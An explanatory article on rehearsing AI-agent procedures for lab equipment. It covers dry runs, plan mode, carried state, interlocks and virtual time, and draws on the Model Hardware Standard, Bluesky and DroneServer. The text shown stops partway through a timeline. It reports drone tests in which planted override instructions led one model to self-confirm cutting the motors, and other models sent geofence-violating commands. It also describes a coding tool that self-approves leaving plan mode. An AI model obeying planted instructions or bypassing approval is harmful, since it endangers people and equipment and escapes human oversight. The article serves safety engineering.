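# Dry runs and plan mode for AI-generated procedures on physical equipment

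## What it means to rehearse an agent's procedure

A dry run is a rehearsal of a procedure for physical equipment. The control software works through the program and evaluates every safety check, but it withholds each command that would make a device act, so nothing heats, flows or moves. Operators of machine tools and laboratory robots have long used various kinds of rehearsal. Rehearsal has become more pressing because AI agents now write some of the programs. An AI agent is a language model inside a software system that lets it call tools. If those tools include a pump or a robotic arm, an error in the model's text can flood a sample or drive the arm into a closed lid.

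Plan mode, a feature of some coding assistants, is another way to put a person between an agent's proposal and its effect. In this mode, the agent may read and propose but may not change anything until someone approves its plan. The plan describes what the agent intends to do, whereas a dry run lists what the finished program would have sent to the devices, with the result of each check. The two can differ because an agent can describe a sensible intention and then write a program that does something else.

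### A small bench as the example

The difficulties are easier to see on a small bench than on a factory line. An example is a bench with a lidded heater block, a pump that feeds a vessel, and a robotic arm that collects a plate from the block.

| Part of the bench | Limit or rule | State at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Heater block | 20 to 80 °C, changing by 5 °C a minute | 25 °C |
| Pump | At most 2 mL a minute | Idle |
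| Vessel | Capacity of 10 mL | Holds 4 mL |
| Arm | May enter only with the lid open and the block at or below 40 °C | Outside |

A procedure, in the sense used here, is an ordered program of device actions, waits and conditions. An AI agent has written this one:

1. Close the lid.
2. Heat the block to 65 °C.
3. Pump 1.5 mL a minute for 5 minutes.
4. Hold for 30 minutes.
5. Cool the block to 40 °C.
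6. Open the lid.
7. Remove the plate with the arm.

The bench has limit checks, which test whether a commanded value is within a device's permitted range. It also has one interlock, a rule that forbids an action while another condition holds. The interlock keeps the arm out while the lid is closed or the block is hotter than 40 °C.

Every number in the program passes its limit check. The temperature, 65 °C, is between 20 and 80, and the pump rate, 1.5 mL a minute, is less than 2. But the program would still overflow the vessel, because five minutes at that rate adds 7.5 mL and the vessel has room for only 6. Catching this requires checking the rate together with the duration and the 4 mL already in the vessel.

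### From a line of text to a hot block

In step 2, the agent emits a tool call, a piece of structured text that names an operation and its arguments, such as "set temperature, block, 65". The text does not heat the block by itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agents that change things outside the chat window, distinguishes between the model, which proposes an action, the harness, which mediates it, and the environment, where the change happens. The harness is the software around the model that holds the list of available tools, the permissions, the approval prompts and the retry rules. Zhu and Cai note that because a tool call has a definite form, the service that receives it can authenticate the caller, validate the arguments and record the request.

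The harness forwards the call to a driver, often over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for connecting agents to external tools. The driver is software that turns a named command into signals for a particular device. It sends the target temperature to the block's controller, a small computer inside the instrument that keeps reading a sensor and adjusting the current. Nothing physical happens until the current runs through a heating element, which is the actuator. To actuate a device means to cause a physical effect such as motion, heat, flow or voltage.

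A limit check can be placed at almost any of these links. If the agent requested 95 °C, the call could be rejected by the harness before it left the computer, by the driver on arrival, or by the controller's firmware. Well-designed equipment often checks more than once.

The rule about the arm is harder to place because it involves the arm, the lid and the block, and the arm's driver has no information about the block's temperature unless other software supplies it. This kind of software interlock has to sit in a layer that receives data from all three. Hardware interlocks sit beneath the software, typically as a wired circuit that cuts power. Agilent's *Emergency stops*, a manual page for the BenchCel plate-handling robot, recommends adding a main button that halts the robot and every other device on such a circuit at the same time. The robot arm's momentum can still keep it moving after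 someone presses the button.

A dry run has to stop a command somewhere between the agent's tool call and the device, and where it stops determines which checks run. If it stops at the tool call, the driver's limits are never applied, so a value that the driver would reject can pass the dry run. If it stops inside the driver, at the last instruction before a signal leaves for the device, all the software above that point behaves as it would in a real run. No dry run can test the controller's firmware limits or the wired circuit, because neither receives a signal.

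### The Model Hardware Standard

Until recently, giving an agent control of equipment was a large engineering project for most laboratories. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says integrating a facility's hardware usually takes weeks or months, most of which specialists spend building one-off links between devices. On 27 August 2026, the company opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared driver specification meant to shorten this to hours or minutes, as CNA's *Anthropic unveils new framework allowing AI agents to operate physical devices* reported that day. MHS grew out of a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

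An MHS driver is built on simple primitives that let an agent *read*, as in "get temperature", or *write*, as in "set temperature". The device's owners describe it in ordinary language, including facts that can't be learned from the code, such as the weight of an arm. The driver uses these descriptions to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor who restricts the speeds and angles at which an agent may move a heavy arm.

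Agents can control MHS devices over MCP, from a command line, or through code files that chain driver commands together. Shivam writes in *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* that MHS standardises the interface to the hardware, and MCP is one way to reach it. An approval prompt in an MCP server therefore does not stop a script that the agent starts from the command line. The driver seems a better place for a dry-run switch, because the code files also consist of driver commands. Even there, a raw-access channel, a general-purpose route that forwards arbitrary commands or code to the device, could let an action bypass the switch.

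The early trials also show that the way commands reach the equipment varies from one instrument to the next. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a software company's account of the trials, describes a setup at Carnegie Mellon University with a liquid handler, a plate reader, an arm and cameras on three computers. The arm is controlled by a scheduler that watches a directory for job files, the liquid handler only by Windows scripting, and the plate reader only through an on-screen interface. The Carnegie Mellon team wrote the drivers and the coordinating software in about eight hours. A dry run on this setup would withhold a command from the arm by not saving a file, and from the plate reader by not clicking a button. Whoever builds the dry run has to identify the action that sends a command to each instrument and block it.

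Cutting integration time to eight hours also removes a safeguard that nobody designed. A specialist who spent weeks on an integration had probably thought about most of the commands the system could send, but perhaps no one has done so for a driver written that morning.

In another trial, QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, had Claude improve the script that recovers a laser's frequency after a disturbance, over hundreds of unattended passes overnight. According to noze, the agent often stopped to ask for confirmation before actions it rated as even slightly risky, and some experiments stayed paused until morning. QuEra sensibly preferred this to too little caution. A rehearsal in the afternoon might have brought up some of those questions while someone was still in the building to answer them.

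Anthropic does not mention a dry run in its announcement of MHS. The closest thing to one is in Strands Agents' *Robots working together*, a companion post about Amazon's toolkit for connecting agents to robots. In that post, devices on an MHS network declare their bounds, interlocks and emergency stops, and agents operate within these by default. A simulated robot can also appear on the network beside real ones, but the post does not describe a mode in which a real device's driver runs with its output cut off.

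Researchers at Carnegie Mellon induced six faults to see whether the system would refuse to proceed: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system stopped the procedure in all six cases before any hardware moved. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* also reports this result. It is encouraging because a dry run needs checks that run before motion, but six cases are a small sample. All six faults also concern the state of the equipment at one moment. None resembles the overfull vessel, where the error is in the program and the equipment is working properly.

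The text of the standard would settle the matter, but Anthropic has shared it only within the preview. On 29 August, noze found no official repository and no public licence, conformance tests or written security model. In late September, Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other*, drawing on a report in *Nature*, said that selected research groups had early access and that a free release was still to come. The preview drivers may therefore have a dry-run mode that outsiders don't know about.

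Other companies are moving in the same direction as Anthropic. HeadTopics' *Tecan and NVIDIA Deploy OpenShell for Secure AI Lab Control*, a machine-generated summary of a trade report, describes agents that plan, simulate and execute protocols on instruments from Tecan, which makes liquid handlers.

### What executes and what moves

People use "dry run", "simulation" and "test run" loosely. This does little harm in an office, but next to a robotic arm it helps to ask what executes and what moves.

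| Activity | What executes | What moves | What a person can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mode | The agent's reading and drafting; no step of the procedure | Nothing | What the agent intends, and whether it understood the request |
| Dry run | The program, its limit checks and its software interlocks, with every actuating command withheld | Nothing | Which commands the program would send, in what order, and which checks would refuse them |
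| Simulation with a digital twin | The program, against a software model of the particular equipment | Only the model | How the equipment would probably behave, as far as the model is accurate |
| Physical trial with empty labware | The program, on the real devices | The real devices, without samples or reagents | Real timings, clearances and mechanical faults |

On the example bench, these activities would reveal different things. In plan mode, the agent might write that it will warm the block, add reagent, incubate and collect the plate, and a reviewer would approve because nothing is wrong with the plan as a statement of intent. A dry run could report that step 3 leaves 11.5 mL in a 10 mL vessel. To do so, it needs carried state, a running record of the equipment's expected condition after each step. A digital twin, a software model that predicts the physical behaviour of particular equipment,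 might show the block overshooting 65 °C before it settles. A trial with empty labware might catch the arm clipping the edge of the lid, but it would miss the overfilled vessel because the pump would draw no liquid.

The line between a dry run and a simulation is slightly blurred. A dry run that assumes the block warms by 5 °C a minute and that volumes add up already contains a small, crude model of the bench. The useful distinction is that a dry run executes the program with the actual control software and its checks, so the result is evidence about them, while a digital twin predicts how the physical materials will behave. That prediction may be excellent even if the simulation never used the driver that will run on the day.

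The Strands Agents post shows how little can separate rehearsal from physical motion. A developer who creates a robot in that toolkit gets a physics simulation of a standard industrial arm by default. The simulation becomes a digital twin only once somebody has modelled the particular arm, its fixture and its surroundings. To drive the physical arm, the developer changes one argument to "real" and leaves the rest of the agent's code as it was. This is convenient, but an agent that writes its own code files may be able to make the change itself.

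### Three products that strain the definitions

Agilent uses the terms almost the other way round. In *Simulating the protocol run*, a manual page for Agilent's laboratory automation software, a simulation is a virtual run in which neither robots nor labware move. For a dry run, the operator turns the simulation off, loads empty labware and lets the robots move, so that the software can measure how long tasks take. The software starts with a default of 5 seconds per task. Once a dry run reaches a steady state, it replaces the default with the measured average, which makes later simulations more realistic. In the table's terms, this dry run is a physical trial. Someone who agrees to "a dry run" expecting nothing to move could have a hand inside the machine when the arm starts.

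One of Agilent's simulation settings, however, comes close to a dry run in the sense used here. The software offers three levels of simulation quality. The slowest and most accurate level queries each device's plugin to ensure that every move is physically permissible, while the faster levels skip those queries. Two people can therefore both truthfully report that a protocol passed simulation, even if only one of them selected the level in the options menu that checks the devices' constraints. If a protocol needs a device that someone has disabled, and no equivalent is available, the software shows a warning and offers to skip the affected tasks, so a simulation can also finish without covering the whole procedure.

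"Dry run" has its own meaning in machine shops. MTConnect, a standard vocabulary for data from manufacturing equipment, defines *ControllerModeOverride.DryRun* as a test mode in which a machine performs all of its normal functions except making a part. If the machine has a spindle, the spindle stops. This removes one dangerous kind of actuation but leaves the others. On a milling machine, the axes can still travel along the programmed path without cutting, so the operator can watch for collisions.

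An agent that queries a milling machine and finds that DRY_RUN is ON could easily misjudge the risk, because the machine's table still moves in that mode. A model trained on a lot of text about software will probably associate the phrase with commands that have no effect, and may treat the machine as safe to experiment with. Any system that mixes laboratory and factory equipment needs a flag that indicates whether actuators are live, and should not infer this from the name of a mode.

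Tabnine's *Plan Mode* documents a command-line coding assistant in which planning is read-only, except that the agent may write plan files in a designated directory. It may inspect and search files, and may use read-only MCP tools after explicit confirmation. Execution waits for the user's approval. But when the tool runs headless (with no person at the terminal, as on a server that tests code automatically), it approves its own entry into and exit from plan mode, then switches to "YOLO mode" for execution. In coding tools, that name generally means the agent acts without asking.

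Grida's *Plan Mode*, a specification from a maker of design software, sets a strict standard for plan mode. The agent may propose moving from planning to execution, but it must not be able to make that move itself. There must be a plan, a person must have the chance to review it, and a human act must authorise the change. The specification also calls for the host software to remove the dangerous tools during planning, because an instruction not to use them depends on the model's compliance. Tabnine's restrictions on tools go a long way towards meeting this. Its headless behaviour fails the standard, since no human act stands between the plan and its execution. Grida's document binds nobody outside its own project, but its requirement for human authorisation is hard to argue with, because without it plan mode is only an agent that thinks before it acts.

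The Tabnine case has modest practical importance because the company has stopped active development of the tool and plans to deprecate it after 31 December 2026. But the situation the tool handled badly, running headless with no user to approve a plan, is ordinary in a laboratory. Anthropic presents MHS partly as a way to run experiments round the clock, and when nobody is there at three in the morning to approve a plan, the safe behaviour is to wait for approval.

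Plan mode also needs some adaptation for hardware. Reading a file in a code repository changes nothing, but an instrument may have to move to take a measurement. A plate reader draws in its tray and flashes a lamp, and a camera may shift its lens to focus. A driver's author could reasonably label either operation a "read". Since plan mode is supposed to leave the bench unchanged, the test for allowing an operation should be whether it actuates anything, regardless of how the driver labels it.

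### A finished program and an agent that is still deciding

The seven steps of the example are a fixed program. The agent does nothing further after writing them, so the rehearsal and the real run execute the same instructions. If step 4 instead required the agent to watch a sensor and hold the temperature until it judged the reaction complete, a rehearsal could establish much less about the procedure, even though it would look almost the same on paper.

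Zhu and Cai treat the thing under test as a configured system, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment, and U the user or institution that delegates authority. A dry run leaves H mostly in place and replaces part of E with a record of what the equipment would be doing. With a fixed program, M has finished its work before the rehearsal begins, so it cannot cause any difference between the rehearsal and the run. When the agent still makes decisions during the run, M is active in both, and in the rehearsal it responds to readings that the software made up. The real sensor will return other values, and the agent may choose differently. It may do so even if the values are identical, because language models commonly choose their words with some randomness, so one rehearsal of a live agent is only a sample of its behaviour.

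The agent made decisions of this sort in the MHS trials. At Carnegie Mellon, as noze recounts, it ran a dose-response experiment with a top concentration of 200 µg/mL, found that the readings saturated, discarded the plate and ran a fresh one with a top concentration of 100 µg/mL, all without a person's involvement. This was a good decision. At the biotechnology company Genentech, the agent made a bad one. When bubbles in a viscous sample caused an error, it retried in the same well with different settings, which stirs the liquid and makes more bubbles. The researchers had to explain the physics to it. A rehearsal of the original program would have included neither decision.

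A fixed procedure can still be complex. QuEra's recovery script is a decision tree that reads the instruments and adjusts only the controls that the readings indicate. In a blind test with no agent involved, it restored the laser's frequency 695 times out of 700. Such a program can take many paths, and a single rehearsal may follow only one of them, but a person can list and examine all of them in the code, which isn't possible with everything an agent might think of.

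The obvious policy is to have the agent commit to a program, rehearse that program, and treat any later change as a new program that needs its own rehearsal. Current practice already tends toward this for other reasons. Anthropic recommends code files for long tasks and for operations that run faster than the model can reason, and describes Claude exploring a laser by trial and adjustment before writing what it had learned into a deterministic script. That exploration happened on live equipment, and rehearsing the eventual script does not cover it.

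The policy also has a drawback, because a strict version would have made the Carnegie Mellon agent stop after the spoiled plate and wait for approval of the second run. One compromise is to let the agent choose within a fixed range and rehearse both ends of it. If the agent may hold the block at 65 °C for 20 to 40 minutes, rehearsing both times covers most of what could go wrong with the bench, but not the risk that a sample spoils after half an hour. Another compromise is to let the agent do nothing at run time except stop. A doctoral student at the University of Washington has an agent that works roughly this way, watching the curves during a DNA amplification and halting the procedure at the right moment. But stopping can also cause problems. If the agent halts the example program during step 4, the plate stays in a block at 65 °C behind a closed lid, and the interlock keeps the arm out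 until something cools the block and opens the lid.

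## Running the safety checks when nothing moves

At step 3 of the example program, the agent calls the pump's driver with a rate and a duration. A rehearsal that replaces only the driver's last instruction, the one that writes to the device, takes the call through five steps:

1. Check that the call is well formed: the operation exists, and every argument is present and has the right type.
2. Check the limits. The requested 1.5 mL a minute is below the pump's maximum of 2.
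3. Check the interlocks. The only one on this bench concerns the arm, so it does not forbid pumping.
4. Work out the carried state after the command and check that too. The vessel's volume rises by the rate multiplied by the duration, and the total has to fit.
5. Record the command that the driver would have sent, and give the program the reply it would get after a successful write.

Checking a call's form and limits requires only the call itself. Interlock and volume checks also depend on the state of the bench. Nothing on the bench changes during a dry run, so these checks must use the carried state, which is the only record of the changes earlier steps would have made.

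If a dry run stops whenever a command fails a safety check, the agent sees only one error at a time. The run can instead continue and give the agent a full list, but every later result then assumes a step that would never have happened, and the record should mark which results these are.

### Checks that pass too easily

Even the check on form can be strict or lenient. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026) describes PhysKit, a toolkit for experiments run by agents. Its gate rejects any proposal that omits a required setting instead of filling in a default. If the pump's driver supplied a missing duration, the dry run's record would contain a complete command that nobody had written, and a reviewer would have no reason to question it. PhysKit's users also set the safety limits at levels the hardware can sustain, below its absolute maximum.

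A correctly formatted call, such as "set temperature, block, 95", can still be dangerous. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, cite a test in which MCP's own format validation stopped none of 138 calls that exceeded the caller's permissions and 1% of calls that resulted from malicious instructions planted in the model's input. Validation against a device description that also listed capabilities and permitted ranges stopped 100% and 78% of these calls, respectively.

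A limit check can also run every time and never trigger. Ramos Silva and Burke built DroneServer, an MCP server through which language models command drones. The software library it uses is documented to report battery charge as a fraction between 0 and 1, but with one autopilot it returned 77.0 for a battery at 77%. DroneServer's low-battery threshold was 0.25, so a dry run would have listed the battery check as passed even when the battery was nearly flat. Ramos Silva and Burke found the mismatch and now convert the reading.

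One defence is to include commands that should fail. A rehearsal of the bench could begin by requesting 95 °C and confirming that the driver refuses. DroneServer's safety suite has 29 cases that test what the server blocks. Four of them use commands it should allow, because a guard that blocked everything would pass a suite made up only of attacks.

### Where to cut the path

Bluesky, a Python library for controlling experiments at X-ray facilities, makes it easy to separate a procedure from the hardware. A Bluesky procedure, called a plan, only produces messages such as "set" and "read", and a separate component called the RunEngine turns these into communication with hardware. Bluesky's *Simulation and Error Checking* describes three ways to rehearse a plan. A developer can pass it to a function that reads the messages without executing them, run it on the real RunEngine with simulated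 devices, or redefine the RunEngine's commands so that "set" only reports what it would have done. The last method replaces the device write with a recorder, as in the list above.

Reading the messages is the simplest method, but it skips any driver code that runs only on a real "set". The function `summarize_plan` prints each move and reading in order, and `check_limits` raises an error if, for instance, a scan would take a motor to −3,000 when its range ends at −1,000. According to Bluesky's *Release History* (2020), `check_limits` now calls each device's own checking method instead of looking up stored limits, so whoever writes the driver can add a more elaborate test. `check_limits` still tests only one value on one device at a time, so if used alone on the example bench, it would pass all seven steps, including the one that overfills the vessel.

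These checks depend on plans sending their commands as messages. Bluesky's *Message Protocol* says plans must never communicate with hardware directly, because the RunEngine can't track a device it didn't set in motion. A plan that breaks this rule can move a motor during a dry run.

Beam Bots, a framework for programming robots, has a simulation mode that works at a lower level, replacing each real actuator with a simulated one while commands and motion messages flow as usual. The program must still arm the robot (enable it to move) before sending commands, so a program that forgets to do this fails in simulation just as it would on the real robot. By default, however, the framework does not start the hardware controllers, so the simulation does not test any limits they enforce.

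Its simulated actuators also clamp positions to the joint's limits, so if a program sends a joint past its end stop, the joint stops there and the program carries on. On the bench, the same behaviour would reduce a request for 95 °C to the 80 °C limit, and the record would show a permissible temperature. Clamping is a sensible way to protect a motor, but a rehearsal should reveal the mistake, either by refusing the command or by recording the requested value beside the clamped one.

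The driver for Universal Robots arms in ROS 2, an open-source robotics framework, offers two places to cut. ROS's *Simulation* describes mock hardware that stands in for the arm directly beneath the driver, mainly to test how the controllers and the hardware interface fit together. Four functions don't work with it:

- The driver cannot broadcast the position of the tool's tip.
- It cannot hand a whole trajectory to the arm for execution.
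- Force mode does not start.
- The driver reports a failure whenever a program sets an input or output pin, because it cannot verify that the pin changed.

The pin error is a false alarm, and people who see enough false alarms stop reading the errors. A mock that confirmed every write would be no better, because its record would look like evidence that the output worked. A clearer approach would be to let the program continue as if the write had succeeded, but record the write as "withheld".

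The other place is further down, at the arm's controller. The driver sends its commands in full to a simulated controller in URSim, the arm maker's simulator, which works the same as a real arm as far as the driver is concerned. This runs more of the real software, but the separation between rehearsal and motion now depends on the robot's network address in the launch command. If that address belonged to a real arm, the arm would carry out the rehearsal.

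*Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) applies a similar approach to microscopes, using a simulator that connects through the same software adapter as the instrument. All its reported tests ran against the simulator, so they provide evidence about the software above the adapter but very little about how a microscope would respond.

The latest possible place to cut is the power to the actuators. The whole chain stays connected, so the run tests even the controller's firmware limits. But the controller on the example bench would then hold a target of 65 °C, and the block could start heating when someone restored the power, even with no program running. For most benches, the last instruction in the driver is a better place to cut.

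A dry run needs to withhold some software actions as well as physical commands. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent whose requests pass through checks in the agent's own process, in a backend and in a service beside the instrument. The device service checks whether the method is on an approved list and whether the instrument is in a suitable state, so a dry run that stopped in the agent's process would miss both checks. But along the way, the backend creates a record of a submitted measurement, and the device service claims the instrument. A dry run that followed this path unmodified would leave a database record of a measurement that never happened and might prevent a colleague from using the instrument.

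### A running total for the vessel

Software usually comes with tests. For a program that acts on the physical world, as Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, point out, someone has to build whatever judges it. For the overfilled vessel, this takes only a little bookkeeping, because the carried state supplies the 4 mL that the pump command leaves out:

4 + (1.5 × 5) = 11.5 mL

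That is more than the vessel's 10 mL, so the rehearsal refuses the step.

The agent responds by shortening the pumping to 3 minutes, which brings the total to 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 mL. The carried state for the revised program then looks like this:

| After | Lid | Block | Vessel | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Unknown | 25 °C | 4 mL | Outside |
| 1. Close the lid | Closed | 25 °C | 4 mL | Outside |
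| 2. Heat to 65 °C | Closed | 65 °C | 4 mL | Outside |
| 3. Pump for 3 minutes | Closed | 65 °C | 8.5 mL | Outside |
| 4. Hold for 30 minutes | Closed | 65 °C | 8.5 mL | Outside |
| 5. Cool to 40 °C | Closed | 40 °C | 8.5 mL | Outside |
| 6. Open the lid | Open | 40 °C | 8.5 mL | Outside |
| 7. Remove the plate | Open | 40 °C | 8.5 mL | Outside, holding the plate |

Nobody recorded the lid's starting position, so it is unknown until step 1 closes the lid. Before step 7, the interlock checks the lid position and block temperature in the state carried forward from the earlier steps. The lid is open and the block is at 40 °C in that state, so the interlock allows the arm to enter.

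The repair cuts the reagent added to the vessel from the 7.5 mL the agent originally specified to 4.5 mL. That may be too little for the reaction, and none of these checks can detect the problem. Emptying the vessel first would have kept the full dose. Either repair would produce the same "all checks passed" result, so a person reviewing the revised program needs to see that the amount changed.

The result also depends on the vessel actually starting with 4 mL. If a colleague has topped it up to 6 mL since someone last measured it, the revised program ends at 10.5 mL and the vessel overflows, even though the rehearsal found no problem. The software can calculate the exact limit, which is that the program is safe for the vessel as long as it starts with no more than 5.5 mL. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes VERID, a system that tries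 to keep the starting state current. It maintains a digital twin of the live equipment, and before any physical action it copies the twin's present state and runs the agent's commands on the copy.

A rehearsal that doesn't carry state from one step to the next can get even simple motion wrong. A tutorial for Bluesky warns that summaries of relative scans, in which a motor moves a set distance either side of its current position, are wrong because the simulators use the motor's live position. Suppose a motor with a limit of 1,000 is now at 0, and a plan moves it to 900 and then scans 200 either side. The real scan would reach 1,100, but a check that starts from the live position would pass it as a scan from −200 to 200. The tutorial's workaround is to read the position first and write the scan in absolute positions, which helps only if nothing earlier in the plan moves the motor.

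*LabEvolver* is a system for robotic wet-lab work that puts carried state at the centre of its checks. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LabEvolver*, define a gate that an action must pass before it reaches the robot:

Γ(s, a) = Γ_intf(s, a) ∧ Γ_proc(s, a) ∧ Γ_phys(s, a)

Here *s* is the laboratory's current state and *a* is the proposed action. The action has to pass all three tests: its call must be well formed, and the action must be consistent with the progress of the experiment and physically feasible. The procedural test, for example, stops the arm from picking up the pH meter while it is still holding a test tube. If the action passes, the robot performs it, and the software computes the next state from the old state, the action and any feedback, such as a new reading from the balance.

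LabEvolver's gate checks real runs. A dry run could use the same three tests, but it would need a substitute for the feedback that real actions produce.

### What a thermometer should read when nothing has heated up

A simulated reading could be the last real value, the value the program commanded, a value from a model, or "unknown". Each leads to a different verdict when the program has a mistake. The table shows the arm interlock's response at step 7 in three faulty versions of the example. In all three, the block is actually above 40 °C, so the interlock should refuse.

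| The read returns | The agent leaves out the cooling step | The agent starts cooling but does not wait | The agent waits 5 minutes, but the block cools more slowly than 5 °C a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last real value, 25 °C | Admits the arm | Admits the arm | Admits the arm |
| Commanded value | Refuses | Admits the arm | Admits the arm |
| Modelled value | Refuses | Refuses | Admits the arm |
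| "Unknown" | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |

The last real value is the worst choice for anything the procedure changes, but it works well for things the procedure doesn't change, such as room temperature. Using the commanded value treats a condition as met as soon as it is requested, even if the equipment would not have reached it yet. A modelled value accounts for that difference, provided that the rehearsal can advance time and the model is about right. Treating the value as "unknown" never lets the arm in wrongly, but it also prevents a correct program from passing the check.

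Existing tools mix these approaches. For example, genie_python, a library for scripting experiments at the ISIS neutron source in Britain, has a simulation mode that offers several of them. The library's *Simulating Scripts* explains that a quantity starts with the placeholder INITIAL_VALUE, and that once a script has set it to 10, reading it returns 10. Nobody will mistake the placeholder for a real reading, such as a temperature. Users can also supply their own starting values or copy in the instrument's current ones.

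The same library lets a script detect whether it is running in simulation and behave differently if so. This is useful for suppressing a plot, but the simulation does not test any branch that the script skips.

Bluesky has a helper for reading a single value that returns 0 by default when no live RunEngine is executing the plan. On the example bench, 0 is below the threshold of 40, so an interlock that used it would let the arm in while the block was at 65 °C. A developer can change the default, and ought to choose one that makes the check fail. Reading the real instrument instead isn't always safe. According to the tutorial, a direct `.get()` call in a plan still sends a query over the network while `summarize_plan` is running, which is harmless for a thermometer but could set a plate reader in motion.

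A dry run cannot choose a branch when the program decides what to do next from a reading that is "unknown". Bluesky cannot summarise plans with adaptive logic, and *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) limits its safety guarantee to scripts whose hardware operations do not depend on measurements.

In real flight, when DroneServer's data about the drone are stale or absent, it still accepts commands that make the vehicle safer, such as landing, and refuses those that add energy, such as taking off. On the bench, the same rule would permit stopping the pump and forbid heating the block. A rehearsal can be less strict, since nothing is at risk. It is probably best to return modelled values where a model exists, return "unknown" elsewhere, and attach the origin of each value to every verdict that relied on it. A reviewer would then see that the arm's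 clearance at step 7 depends on an assumed cooling rate and leaves no margin below the 40 °C threshold.

### Refusals that do not depend on the model

Good language models often refuse dangerous requests without being told to, so it is somewhat unclear how much the surrounding checks contribute. Wang and colleagues counted how often LabEvolver's gate stopped a proposal while agents tried to bring a solution to pH 5. They report that LabEvolver had 60% fewer stopped proposals and took 48.2% less time than ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The 60% comes from small counts, as the gate stopped five proposals under ReAct and two under LabEvolver over three runs, each with a different language model.

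The fall also reflects better proposals, since LabEvolver gives the agent lessons from earlier trials. It doesn't measure what the gate let through. A run in which the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B worked without those lessons is more informative. The gate stopped 15 of the model's proposals, and the model still reached the target. A mediocre planner could finish because the gate was rejecting its errors. However, people wrote the safety rules, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may not cover unfamiliar kinds of failure.

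In the larger DroneServer test, Ramos Silva and Burke ordered eleven model configurations to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres north, far outside the permitted zone. They ran five trials per configuration on each of two autopilots, for a total of 110. The autopilots were simulated, but the server and its safety checks were the same ones used to fly real drones. The simulation therefore replaced only what lies below the checks, as it should in a dry run. The drone stayed inside the zone in every trial. In 48 trials the model declined in its reply and sent no command. In the other 62 it sent the command, and the server's geofence, a check on permitted positions, blocked it.

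So the models alone would have stopped fewer than half of the flights. The server's safety checks stopped the rest, and took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per call across 80,551 calls.

Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge the limits of their evidence. They wrote the safety tests for their own server, ran them in simulation and had no outside team attack the server. The geofence trials also repeat a single order, and its destination, 50 kilometres away, is about as easy to catch as a heater setting of 5,000 °C.

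Another mission tested the server with a forged override that told the model to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs. The server compared the requested altitude with a maximum and rejected the climb every time. Cutting the motors required a confirmation code, but the server included the code in its reply to the request, so a misled model could confirm the command itself by sending the code back. Grok 4.20 with reasoning off did this in all ten trials and cut the simulated drone's motors. With reasoning on, it refused every time.

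Bounds checks can also fail if the server interprets a number using a different unit or reference point from the one intended. Drone software measures altitude from sea level, from the launch point, or downwards. Five times in DroneServer's code, confusion among these turned "20 m above home" into a command to fly underground. On the bench, similar errors can come from confusing millilitres with microlitres, or from giving a pump rate per second when the driver expects one per minute. The recorder should therefore log the unit and reference point with every value it withholds.

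## Virtual time in a rehearsal

The revised program holds the block at 65 °C for 30 minutes, but a rehearsal can be shortened by skipping such waits. Opentrons, which makes liquid-handling robots, documents this practice for its dry runs, in which the robot still moves. The programmer wraps each delay in a condition so that it happens only in a real run, and skips heating and cooling time in the same way. Skipping them makes sense when someone is watching the arm to check that it puts the plate in the right place.

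Skipping every wait without advancing the rehearsal's clock doesn't work when the checks depend on temperatures and volumes, because those change with time. The modelled block stays at 25 °C, so the arm's interlock can't catch a missing cooling step. Timeouts can't expire, and a limit on how long a sample may stay hot can't be exceeded. A limit on how often a pump may start in an hour can raise a false alarm, since all the starts seem to happen at the same moment.

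A virtual clock lets a rehearsal account for the passage of time without waiting. After each step, the rehearsal moves the clock forward by the step's modelled duration and calculates what would have changed in the meantime.

### Jumping from one event to the next

The usual method is discrete-event simulation. An event is anything that happens at a definite time, such as a pump stopping. The rehearsal keeps a queue of events with their times and works through it as follows:

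1. Set the clock to zero, load the starting state and put the program's first action in the queue.
2. Remove the earliest event and move the clock straight to its time.
3. Update the carried state to that time, including any temperature or volume that has been changing since the previous event.
4. Evaluate the limit checks and interlocks that apply to the event, then record its effect.
5. Add the events that follow from it. Starting the heater, for example, adds the moment when the block will reach its target.
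6. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

This procedure also works when two devices run at once. If the program started the heater and the pump together, the queue would hold "pump stops" at minute 3 and "block reaches 65 °C" at minute 8, and the clock would advance to each in that order. Both would be finished after 8 minutes, whereas adding their durations gives 11. The Protocol Timer from Opentrons estimates a run's length by adding up the steps. This estimate is right for a robot that does one thing at a time but too long when steps overlap.

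A rehearsal that jumps from one event to the next can miss what happens between them. The agent's original program pumped for 5 minutes, but the vessel would have been full after 4, when no command was due. A check at the end of pumping still catches that, because the volume only goes up. It would not catch a temperature that rose past a limit and fell back before the next event. The remedy is to calculate when a changing quantity will cross a limit and add that moment to the queue as an event.

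### Sixty-six minutes on the bench

To run the example this way, the rehearsal needs a duration for each step. The bench's description gives a single rate of temperature change for the block, 5 °C a minute. That is right for heating, but this block can only cool by losing heat to the room, at about 1 °C a minute, so the model needs a separate cooling rate. The lid and the arm take only seconds, so the timeline omits them.

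| Virtual time | Event | Block | Vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Lid closes, heating starts | 25 °C | 4 mL |
| 8 min | Block reaches its target, pump starts | 65 °C | 4 mL |
| 11 min | Pump stops, hold starts | 65 °C | 8.5 mL |
| 41 min | Hold ends, cooling starts | 65 °C | 8.5 mL |
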